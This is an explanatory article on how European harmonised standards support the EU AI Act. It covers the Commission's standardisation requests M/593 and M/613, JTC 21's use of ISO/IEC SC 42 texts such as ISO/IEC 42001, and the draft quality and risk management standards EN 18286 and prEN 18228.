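# European standards for the EU AI Act and their relation to ISO/IEC SC 42

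## Harmonised standards and the Commission's request

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its main technical requirements concern high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk either because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is part of a product, such as a lift, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

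The Act sets out the results that high-risk AI systems must achieve and leaves most of the technique open. Voluntary technical standards are meant to supply the detail. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers (the organisations that use the system), human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. *Article 17*, in the Future of Life Institute's online text, requires the provider to have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act, documented in written policies, procedures and instructions.

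This division of labour dates from 1985, well before the AI Act. Since then, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left technical details to European standards, as the European Commission recalled in a reply to the European Ombudsman. AI is a less familiar subject for these standards, which for products such as lifts or toys deal mostly with physical harm. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) notes that nobody had yet built detailed specifications for high-risk AI on the basis of product safety law, in particular for risks to fundamental rights.

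### From request to presumption of conformity

A standard gains legal effect under the AI Act only as a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets the general procedure, and Article 40 of the AI Act attaches the legal effect. The steps are these:

1. The Commission adopts a standardisation request, a formal decision that fixes what the standards must contain and a deadline. The organisations that receive it have one month to say whether they accept.
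2. Those organisations draft the standards by consensus, and their national members adopt them.
3. The Commission, together with the organisations, assesses whether each text complies with the request.
4. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements that it aims to cover, the Commission must publish its reference in the Official Journal of the EU "without delay". This publication is the citation.
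5. From then on, authorities must presume that a system which conforms to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

Under Article 40, the presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A company that sells software for ranking job applicants and follows a cited standard on logging has a presumption of conformity for Article 12, on record-keeping, but none for Article 14, on human oversight. If the standard covers only half of Article 12, the presumption applies only to that half.

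Each standard has an annex, Annex ZA, that shows which legal provisions its clauses cover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the request now in force for AI, calls it Annex Z and requires it to list the relevant requirements that the standard does not cover. If a clause only refers to another standard, drafters may not claim that the clause covers what that other standard deals with. They must also clearly separate the clauses that a provider needs for legal compliance from the rest.

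The European Commission explains in its published answers on the standards that the presumption of conformity places the burden of proof on public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. They may succeed, so the presumption is much weaker than an approval. It is also not a certificate, and the provider still has to carry out the conformity assessment and compile the technical documentation. A member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard falls short of the law, and the Commission may then refuse, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

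Harmonised standards are voluntary, since the European Union's Regulation 1025/2012 defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Point 7 in the European Commission's online text of *Annex IV*, the annex on technical documentation, requires a provider to list the cited harmonised standards it has applied, in full or in part. A provider that has applied none must describe in detail how it meets the requirements for high-risk systems and list any other standards and specifications it has used. That list can include an international standard as evidence, but applying one does not give a presumption of conformity.

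Some of the product laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards. The Act's 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission may adopt itself when adequate harmonised standards are missing. A gap in the AI standards can therefore prevent self-assessment of a product that would otherwise qualify.

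The presumption of conformity in Article 40 covers Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contains the requirements for the systems themselves. The quality management duty in Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers. On a literal reading, a cited quality management standard such as the planned EN 18286 would therefore give no presumption for Article 17 itself, although the Commission has requested a standard on that article. The 2026 amendment does mention a "presumption of conformity" for Sections 2 and 3 together, but only in a new duty to request standards that help providers comply with the AI Act and the Annex I product laws at once. The sentence that creates the presumption for high-risk systems still refers only to Section 2.

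### Who decides what

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees for general and for electrotechnical subjects, received the AI request. They had already set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI in June 2021, with a Danish secretariat. CEN-CENELEC says the committee identifies and adopts suitable international standards, and produces documents that meet European needs and support EU law.

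The main international source is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the AI committee of the worldwide standards organisations ISO and IEC. The Commission did not address its request to SC 42, which has no duty under it. SC 42's texts enter the European system when CEN and CENELEC adopt them, and the Commission has set conditions for adopting them as harmonised standards.

Experts from companies, universities and civil society join JTC 21 through the national standards bodies. Since an amendment of December 2022, only representatives of these bodies may decide whether to accept a request, open a work item needed for it, or adopt, revise or withdraw a resulting standard. To make this rule effective, the text (Council of the European Union, 2022) provides that the Commission should send requests only to an organisation that complies with it. A large company can therefore supply many of the people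 who write a draft, but it has no vote of its own on adoption.

The Commission has the most power when it writes the request and when it decides whether to cite the finished standards. During drafting, it observes and advises. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as non-voting observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts that existed at the time. The Commission maintains, however, that it has no power to interfere with technical content as long as the procedure is lawful and the text agrees with the legislation.

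The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It argued that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations because their texts have legal effect. It relied on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the legal status of harmonised standards. The Commission accepted that the judgment obliges it to monitor the process in detail, but described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had raised a related doubt about the first AI request. The request gave the public interest "a prominent role", but ICCL found it unclear how the Commission would check this when some participants' business models may not serve that interest.

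The Commission's answer is correct but incomplete. It can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act. But several test methods or thresholds may all be compatible with a phrase like "appropriate level", and choosing between them is a matter of technical substance, which the Commission says it does not control.

### Two requests, M/593 and M/613

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and circulated its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) while the Council and Parliament were still negotiating the law. It issued the final version, decision C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023. iTeh's *M/593*, an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists the request under the number standards bodies use for it.

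In M/593, the Commission asked for "European standards" rather than "harmonised standards" because a standard is harmonised only if it supports EU harmonisation legislation, and the AI Act had not yet been adopted. The 2022 draft included the possibility that the Commission would amend the request once the Act was final.

CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in the work in September 2024. In January 2025 the Commission circulated a draft decision that would have amended M/593 provision by provision. The decision it adopted on 23 June 2025, C(2025)3871 (M/613), instead repeals M/593, in Article 4, and replaces it. The Commission said it chose this approach because the changes were extensive and a new decision would be clearer.

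iTeh's *M/613* still carries the label "Amd 1 to M/593", and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) refers to "M/593 (and its Amendment M/613)". The distinction between an amendment and a new decision matters to anyone drafting a standard, because each harmonised standard must refer to the new decision. That decision appears to contain an error. If CEN and CENELEC had refused it, the decision that applied instead would have been "C(2019) 4281 in its version of 22 May 2023", whereas the January draft had correctly named C(2023)3215.

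The list of subjects did not change. It has ten entries, and M/613 ties them to the articles of the final Act:

| Subject requested | Main provision of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk management systems | Article 9 |
| 2. Governance and quality of datasets | Article 10 |
| 3. Record-keeping through logging | Article 12 |
| 4. Transparency and information for users | Article 13 |
| 5. Human oversight | Article 14 |
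| 6. Accuracy | Article 15(3) |
| 7. Robustness | Article 15(4) |
| 8. Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) |
| 9. Quality management systems for providers, including post-market monitoring | Article 17 |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Article 43 |

M/613 has no separate entry for Article 11, on technical documentation, and CEN and CENELEC must cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. For conformity assessment, M/613 allows either a harmonised standard or another kind of specification. For the other nine subjects, it calls for harmonised standards, with further specifications if necessary.

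The description of what the standards must contain changed more. The Commission replaced the whole annex of requirements because, according to the January draft, the final Act was clearer than the proposal behind M/593. Under M/613, specifications on most subjects must "comprehensively cover all elements" of the relevant article. Where applicable, a standard must include test methods and criteria that someone else can verify objectively. Accuracy means a system's capability to perform the task its provider designed it for, and statistical accuracy is only one possible measure of that. The ten sets of documents must also form one system with common terms that do not contradict the Act's definitions.

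M/613 also moved the deadline for CEN and CENELEC's final report from 30 April 2025 to 31 August 2025, which became the deadline for the standards too. It required progress reports quarterly instead of half-yearly and extended the request's expiry from 28 February 2026 to 28 February 2027.

The deadline of 31 August was never realistic. The Commission adopted M/613 on 23 June, 69 days before it. CEN and CENELEC had two months from notification to submit an updated work programme, so their plan was due no earlier than 23 August, eight days before the finished standards. In April they had already told Euronews that the work would probably end in 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025). The most likely explanation is that the Commission kept the date from the January draft, when it was still seven months away, and nobody revised it. The date still has legal consequences,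 because a missed deadline is one of the conditions for common specifications in the European Commission's online text of *Article 41*.

As of December 2026, the Commission's request, M/613, is less than three months from expiring, and it makes no provision for standards unfinished by then. Since a harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, late standards would seem to need an extension of M/613 or a new request.

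M/613 omits some of what Article 40 provides for. The article requires the Commission to request documents on reporting and reducing AI systems' use of energy and other resources, but none of the ten subjects in M/613 deals with this. M/613 also covers only high-risk systems, so it leaves out general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks and on which other companies build their systems. Chapter V of the Act sets separate obligations for providers of these models, and Article 40 allows for harmonised standards on those obligations "as applicable". For general-purpose models, the European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

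## Adopting an ISO/IEC text or writing a European one

When the Commission issued its first AI request in May 2023, SC 42 had already published standards on AI terminology and machine learning systems. JTC 21 could adopt such texts or write its own, and it initially preferred to adopt them. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) called for mirroring the work of ISO and IEC "whenever meaningfully possible" and writing European texts for subjects that nobody else covered or that had "European specificities". However, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists JTC 21's main standards and projects as of July 2026, and all of them are European texts.

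The main reason to write a European text instead of adopting an ISO/IEC one is that the AI Act and SC 42's management standards deal with different risks. The procedures for sharing texts between the international and European levels long predate the Act and work well enough for most subjects.

### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

CEN and ISO signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 to avoid duplicating work. The agreement gives priority to international work. CEN and ISO's 2026 training webinar, *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities*, calls identical standards in both organisations "the highest goal".

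The simplest route is for CEN to adopt a finished ISO standard. The European committee proposes the adoption as a new work item, and the national standards bodies vote on the text at enquiry. If they approve it, CEN skips the formal vote. CEN may also change an ISO text, but it must then explain the changes and give the result a different reference number. ISO texts make up 35% of CEN's portfolio and modified ISO texts only 0.17%, so in practice a European committee either adopts an ISO text unchanged or writes its own.

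ISO and CEN can also develop a standard together, as long as each has an active project for it. ISO leads by default. CEN can lead only if it justifies doing so and a simple majority of the ISO committee's participating members from outside CEN agrees. The lead committee drafts under its own rules, and the other committee comments on early drafts and may send observers. KAN's *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*, a German guide, describes parallel voting as the core of the agreement. The two organisations hold separate ballots on the same text at the same time. Voting on the draft lasts 12 weeks, and the final vote, if there is one, lasts eight. The lead committee resolves the comments from both sides.

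A harmonised standard needs two positive ballots and an Annex Z, which the European committee supplies. Consultants working under a Commission contract also assess whether the draft complies with EU law. According to CEN and ISO, a negative assessment before the final vote suspends that vote for up to 12 weeks. The committees can then revise the draft, which is the recommended course. They can also remove its link to EU law, abandon the project or separate the European text from the international one. If the text is approved, CEN publishes it with Annex Z and ISO publishes it without.

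IEC and CENELEC have their own, more automatic arrangement, the Frankfurt Agreement, which CENELEC (2016) published as its Guide 13. CENELEC normally offers its new projects to IEC first. IEC's drafts go to a parallel European vote without anyone in CENELEC having to ask, unless the committee is on a list of exemptions. If a text does not fit European needs, CENELEC can write "common modifications" to it. CENELEC's *Common modifications to IEC (draft) standards* explains that these may delete parts of the international text.

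The two ballots can have different results. If IEC's members approve a text and CENELEC's reject it, IEC publishes it and CENELEC's technical board decides what to do in Europe. In the reverse case, CENELEC may still adopt the text. The agreement allows for this because an IEC standard is a recommendation, whereas every CENELEC member must implement a European standard unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

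SC 42 works for both ISO and IEC, and JTC 21 for both CEN and CENELEC, so it is not obvious which agreement applies to texts that pass between them, but the evidence points to the Vienna Agreement. JTC 21's business plan mentions transferring work to ISO under that agreement, and the draft standard on AI system logging that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated is labelled "ISO/CEN parallel processing". JTC 21 therefore has to start a project for each SC 42 text it wants, because the Vienna Agreement does not transfer texts automatically.

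### The compatibility test in M/613

The Commission has not ruled out international texts. Recital 16 of M/613 allows harmonised standards to be based "fully or partially" on ISO or IEC standards, but only if their compatibility with the "purpose and approach" of the AI Act can be ensured. Recitals explain a decision and do not bind by themselves. The binding detail is in Annex II, where the European Commission set several conditions that an SC 42 text could fail:

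- **Definitions.** A harmonised standard may not contradict a definition in the Act. If its definition of a term differs without contradicting the Act's, the foreword and Annex Z must point out the difference, and Annex Z must state that the Act's definition prevails.
- **Purpose.** A harmonised standard may not contradict the Act's purpose and scope. If it relies on another standard that has different objectives, such as another approach to product safety, it must disclose this in the same two places.
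- **Fundamental rights.** Drafters must take international work into account "to the extent appropriate" and without prejudice to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- **Chains of references.** If a standard refers to a second standard that in turn refers to a third, every link must be clear and specific. Drafters should avoid such chains altogether.

The last condition complicates the adoption of SC 42's texts, because international management standards commonly borrow terms and methods from one another. JTC 21 must also examine the texts that an SC 42 standard depends on before adopting it as a harmonised standard.

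None of these conditions restricts ordinary adoption. JTC 21 can adopt any suitable SC 42 text as a European standard, but the standard has no effect under the AI Act unless the Commission cites it. The clearest example is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its use of AI. JTC 21 began a project to adopt it on 10 February 2025, according to *Information technology*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) followed on 18 March 2026.

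The prefix "EN" does not by itself mean that a standard gives a presumption of conformity, though a buyer could easily read it that way. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN ISO/IEC 42001 (EVS, 2026) lists "None" under related EU directives or regulations. The Irish entry, NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), carries a general warning that only cited standards give the presumption. JTC 21's own quality management standard, EN 18286, does have that status, and Digital Policy Alert records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

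### Two definitions of risk

The most detailed published case against relying on SC 42's texts comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a JRC brief written soon after the Act entered into force, raises the main objection that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

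The difference goes back to the definition of risk. ISO 31000, the general ISO standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk management, builds on ISO 31000. Under the AI Act, risk depends on two things: "the probability of an occurrence of harm" and how severe the harm would be. The two definitions differ at each point:

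| | ISO 31000 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What risk consists of | An effect, which may be good or bad | A combination of probability and severity |
| Where it comes from | Uncertainty in general | The possible occurrence of harm |
| What it affects | Objectives, which the organisation sets | Health, safety and fundamental rights |

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and places older applicants too low. Under the ISO definition, the company asks how this might affect its objectives. It may find a risk of lawsuits and lost customers and weigh that against the extra sales from releasing the product early. The harm to applicants counts directly if the company has chosen to make fair treatment one of its objectives. Under the Act's definition, the company must estimate how likely the software is to harm applicants and how badly, even if no applicant would ever find out and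 sue.

The Act's wording closely follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writing safety standards, so the conflict is between two traditions within international standardisation, one concerned with managing an organisation and the other with making a product safe. JRC therefore suggests using the harmonised standards for other product safety laws as a reference for AI risk management, with additions for software and fundamental rights.

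JRC's contrast describes the standards' purposes fairly, but it can make SC 42's work sound narrower than it is. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess the consequences of their AI systems for individuals and societies. However, this assessment is part of running the organisation well, and the standard does not require a product to reach a given level of safety before sale. BSI, the British standards body, likewise describes 42001 as a framework for governing AI across an organisation, whereas EN 18286 is for companies that place high-risk systems on the EU market.

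The AI Office also indicated in May 2024 that 42001 was not fully aligned with the final Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft quality management standard. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. Smith adds that 42001 has a problem unrelated to its definition of risk. It lets providers select measures from a list of controls, and a harmonised standard may not leave them to make such arbitrary choices. That freedom suits a standard meant for organisations of every kind, but in a harmonised standard it would let two providers claim the same presumption of conformity after taking very different precautions.

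### Why guidance is not enough

A second problem with ISO/IEC 23894, *Guidance on risk management*, is that it contains only guidance. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation can ignore a recommendation and still conform to the standard. A presumption of conformity depends on a system meeting a standard's requirements, so an authority has nothing to check if the standard has none. JRC therefore concluded that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption.

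Turning every "should" into a "shall" would not solve the problem. JRC also warned against too many requirements, especially abstract ones. "The provider shall consider relevant risks" is formally a requirement, but a short meeting and a note in a file can satisfy it. For the ranking software, a requirement with the verifiable criteria requested in M/613 might require the provider to choose a measure of unequal error rates, justify a limit and test the software against it before release. The standard need not set the limit itself, and JRC accepted that general standards cannot prescribe thresholds for every system.

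JRC had two other reservations. SC 42's texts dealt mainly with organisations, while the Act's requirements cover a product from its conception until after its sale. Existing international standards also did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. The second reservation weakens as SC 42 adds texts. By July 2026 the committee was working on guidance on the risks of generative AI and the quality of its output. But each new generation of systems would create the same gap, in European standards as well as international ones.

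### The case for reuse

JTC 21's delays make adopting a finished ISO/IEC text attractive. The committee's 2022 business plan estimated that a European standard would take three to five years, though it expected to need the standards by the end of 2024. By October 2025, CEN-CENELEC had to create a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, took 13 months from start to publication.

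ANSI (2015), the American standards institute, observed in a note on the Vienna Agreement that companies that sell worldwide prefer the same standards everywhere. A provider that already runs its AI work under ISO/IEC 42001 must now compare that standard with EN 18286, fill the gaps and explain two systems to its auditors. Large companies can do this extra work more easily than small ones.

Trade law also favours adopting ISO/IEC texts. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade contains a code under which standards bodies base their own standards on relevant international ones. A separate European standard can burden foreign suppliers, even unintentionally. Under Article 40(3) of the AI Act, those involved in standardisation are to strengthen global cooperation and take existing international AI standards into account. Refusing to use SC 42's work would be hard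 to reconcile with that.

These are good reasons to start from an international text, but each depends on the text being suitable. Article 40(3) refers to international standards that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". The trade code makes an exception for international standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because they give insufficient protection. CEN-CENELEC gives ISO priority only if ISO's standards meet European legal and market requirements and global players outside Europe apply them too. Adopting an international standard in Europe does little for trade if companies elsewhere ignore it.

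The 13 months it took to adopt 42001 also overstate the speed advantage of adopting an ISO/IEC text, because SC 42 had already spent years writing the standard. EN 18286 took 21 months, from JTC 21's approval of the project in October 2024 to adoption by CEN and CENELEC in July 2026. That was eight months longer than adopting 42001, but it produced a standard that the Commission could cite. EN 18286 also offers global companies some help. According to Smith, its draft included notes for users of 42001 and annexes that map its structure to 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard.

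CEN often reuses ISO texts in its harmonised standards, but not in most of them. CEN and ISO report that 28.5% of the harmonised standards CEN had offered for citation by the end of March 2026 were identical to ISO texts or based on them. JTC 21's choice of European texts is therefore less unusual than its critics might suppose.

### Which SC 42 texts entered the European system

Reuse works best for vocabulary and methods of measurement. A test of how often a language system misidentifies names gives the same result whether the errors harm the organisation or the public. JRC was open to using SC 42's work on transparency, accuracy and the robustness of certain types of AI system. The planned international transparency taxonomy is a structured list of the information that people may need about a system. JRC said it could provide a "solid foundation" if it covered the elements that the Act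 requires. European drafters could then add the requirements.

JTC 21 has followed this pattern for logging. SC 42 and JTC 21 developed ISO/IEC 24970 in parallel, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* links the draft to the AI Act. Meanwhile, JTC 21 wrote prEN 18229-1 on the same subject. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) describes the international work as supplying technical foundations for the European standards. The international text had reached its final draft by June 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the European version as a final draft too.

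The table sorts the main texts by their route into the European system.

| SC 42 text | Route | Place beside the European work |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, concepts and terminology | Adopted as an EN in 2023 | Source of common terms, but the Act's definitions prevail |
| ISO/IEC 23053, framework for machine learning systems | Adopted as an EN in 2023 | Describes systems; JTC 21 has an amendment in its programme |
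| ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on risk management | Adopted as an EN in 2024 | Guidance only; prEN 18228 is the European risk standard |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management system | Adopted as an EN in 2026 | Not accepted as the basis for Article 17; EN 18286 takes that place |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027, bias | Adopted as a technical report in 2023 | Background; prEN 18283 is to set requirements on bias |
| ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Developed in parallel | Technical basis beside prEN 18229-1 |
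| ISO/IEC 25059, quality models | Revision in JTC 21's programme since August 2024 | Terms for specifying and measuring quality |
| ISO/IEC 12792, transparency taxonomy | Published by SC 42 in 2025 | Possible basis for requirements in prEN 18229-2 |
| ISO/IEC 23282, evaluation of language systems | In development at SC 42 in July 2026 | JTC 21 has a European counterpart for computer vision, prEN 18281 |

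AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) and Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) list the adoptions of 23053 and TR 24027, and Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev* lists the revision of 25059. The last two rows are less certain. Portail Qualité lists 12792 and 23282 under SC 42 and not under JTC 21, but it does the same for 24970, for which JTC 21 has a project, so JTC 21 may also be involved in the other two.

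### Free access to the standards

Standards bodies sell their texts, which complicates the use of ISO and IEC material in EU law. The Irish edition of EN ISO/IEC 42001 costs €82 before tax and the Estonian one about €32 with tax. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the copyright holders' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

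The judgment concerned requests under the EU's law on access to documents. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order the European Commission to print them in the Official Journal. The Commission applied the principle to AI in recital 23 of M/613, warning that the harmonised standards it was requesting may be subject to access requests.

ISO and IEC brought their own action against the Commission before the EU's General Court in late 2024, over the release of harmonised standards that contain their material. They have more to lose than CEN and CENELEC. Disclosing a purely European standard would mainly hurt European sales, whereas disclosing a harmonised standard that reproduces an ISO/IEC text could give readers everywhere a free copy of a document that ISO and IEC sell worldwide. JTC 21 could refer to the ISO/IEC text instead of reproducing it, as many standards do. But a provider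 would then have to buy the ISO/IEC document to follow the European one, and the reference would have to meet M/613's conditions on chains of references.

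## What the European quality and risk standards require

JTC 21 wrote its own standards on quality management (EN 18286) and risk management (prEN 18228), although it could have relied on ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894. Only EN 18286 is finished, and the Commission cited it in October 2026. A provider therefore has a cited standard for how it runs its organisation, but almost no cited standards for the AI system itself.

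### EN 18286 on quality management

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to enquiry in October 2025, defines quality as the characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements. Unlike ISO 9001, it does not count customers' expectations as part of quality. By this definition, software for ranking job applicants could satisfy every employer that buys it and still be of poor quality if it kept no proper logs.

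The draft addressed all organisations that provide AI systems. The published scope, which EVS (2026) reproduces, adds that the standard is primarily for organisations in any sector that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. A company that already follows a sector-specific quality standard, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices, can build the new requirements into its existing quality system. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the Commission should publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 that help makers of Annex I products combine systems in this way.

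In the draft, clauses 4 to 7 deal with the organisation's compliance strategy, management, planning and staff. Clause 8 covers building the system, clause 9 operating it and clause 10 reviewing the whole arrangement.

Before design starts, the provider identifies the legal requirements, decides which AI systems the quality management system covers and chooses how to comply with each of Articles 9 to 15. It may use cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. If it uses other standards or its own solution, it must justify the choice in the technical documentation and give objective evidence that the system meets the requirement.

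During design, the provider turns the law into "AI system requirements" that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. A requirement such as "The software shall be appropriately accurate" would fail because nobody could check it. Test plans must include acceptance limits that are numerical or otherwise verifiable, and the provider chooses those limits. The provider must then verify that the system meets its specifications and, before release, validate that it works for its intended purpose.

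After release, the provider monitors the system until nobody uses it any more. It must report a serious incident involving critical infrastructure within two days, one involving a death within ten, and any other within 15. The provider can also plan later changes, such as those to a model that continues to learn, and test and document them in the first conformity assessment. The Act does not count a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider foresaw or planned it in that assessment.

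The provider must also control purchased models, data and services through its quality management system. This may be the hardest duty for a small company that builds on a large developer's model. The draft recommends that the company tell suppliers its requirements, but a supplier with thousands of customers has little reason to accept them.

The draft recommends consulting affected people but does not require it, so a provider that consulted nobody could still conform. In its example of recruitment software, the draft describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential", but the sentence that the example illustrates says only "should consider".

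### What Annex ZA covers

In Annex ZA of the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC matched all thirteen points of Article 17(1) to clauses of the standard:

| Point of Article 17(1) | Subject | Clauses in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Compliance strategy, including changes to systems | 4.4, 9.3.1–9.3.3 |
| (b) | Design and design checks | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 |
| (c), (d) | Quality control, testing and validation | 8.4 |
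| (e) | Standards and other specifications used | 4.4 |
| (f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| (g) | Risk management | 8.1 |
| (h) | Post-market monitoring | 9.4 |
| (i) | Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 |
| (j) | Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| (k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| (l) | Resources and suppliers | 7.1, 9.2 |
| (m) | Responsibilities of management and staff | 5.3.1–5.3.3 |

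The published standard has different clause numbers and a revised table, so a provider should take its references from the final text.

EN 18286 covers point (g) only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. Clause 8.1 requires such a system and names prEN 18228 as one way to build it. Complying with EN 18286 alone cannot show that the system is good enough.

The draft annex also covers the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. It does not cover the rest of Article 11, including the duty to provide the contents listed in Annex IV. The draft table also includes Article 72, on post-market monitoring.

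It marks Article 17(2) as "Not covered". That paragraph lets a provider adapt its quality management system to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. A five-person company that simplifies its procedures must therefore justify the simplification on its own.

The draft table omits several clauses, including those on staff competence and periodic review. On the safer reading, a provider must still meet the omitted clauses to keep the presumption of conformity. The presumption depends only on the listed clauses, but one of these, clause 4.1, requires the provider to maintain its quality management system "in accordance with the requirements of this document".

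Annex ZA also warns that the presumption lasts only while the standard's reference remains in the Official Journal, so users should check the list often. It adds that other EU laws may apply to the same product.

The October 2025 draft names the request as "M/613 C(2023) 3215", but C(2023) 3215 is the decision number for M/593. The remaining standards should not repeat this mistake.

A larger problem is that Article 40 limits the presumption to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, while Article 17 is in Section 3 and Article 72 is in a later chapter. The draft annex has the same limit, because it offers a presumption only for the "corresponding essential requirements", which the draft's definitions also place in Section 2. On a literal reading, only one row of the draft table, the one for the first sentence of Article 11(1), can give a presumption.

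Authorities may well read the law more generously. The Commission requested a standard on Article 17 and then cited that standard. The citation would have achieved little if it had no effect on that article. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer way to show conformity, "especially" with Article 17.

The problem could also disappear for machinery. Under the European Union's amendment, the Commission must add the relevant requirements of Section 2 and Article 17 of the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements. The Machinery Regulation's own presumption of conformity would then cover quality management. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those cited under the AI Act.

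Other providers should keep evidence for every point of Article 17(1), as if they had no presumption of conformity. This adds little work, since EN 18286 already requires most of it.

### prEN 18228 on risk management

JTC 21 finished its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The version that went to enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dates from May 2026. Its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations", the main subject of ISO/IEC 23894. The draft covers damage to property, the environment or infrastructure when that damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

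The method comes from product safety. Several definitions have their source in standards for medical devices, including that of the risk management file, the set of records in which a provider documents its decisions and tests. The process runs as follows:

1. Management adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the provider sets criteria under it.
2. The provider describes the system's intended purpose and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, then identifies hazards, meaning potential sources of harm.
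3. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the result with its criteria.
4. It reduces the risks, verifies that the measures work and evaluates the risk that remains, called residual risk.
5. It judges all the residual risks together, since several small ones may add up to an unacceptable whole.
6. It collects information before and after release and returns to the earlier steps when something changes.

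Severity is harder to estimate for harm to fundamental rights than for injuries. Under a definition that CEN-CENELEC adopted from an earlier version of prEN 18228, the provider considers the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. The provider does not have to express severity as a number.

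### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The provider must set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft does not specify acceptable levels of risk. This is the most disputed part of the standard, because the company that sells a system also decides how much risk to other people's rights is tolerable.

A contributor to the standards forum StandICT.eu said that when a system decides who may enrol in an education programme, wrongly rejecting a student may infringe the right to education, and the system's benefits typically cannot make up for that. The contributor added that there are no adequate methods for defining acceptable residual risk to fundamental rights. A patient who bears the risk of a medical implant usually also gets the benefit, whereas with recruitment software the employer saves time and the rejected applicant bears the loss.

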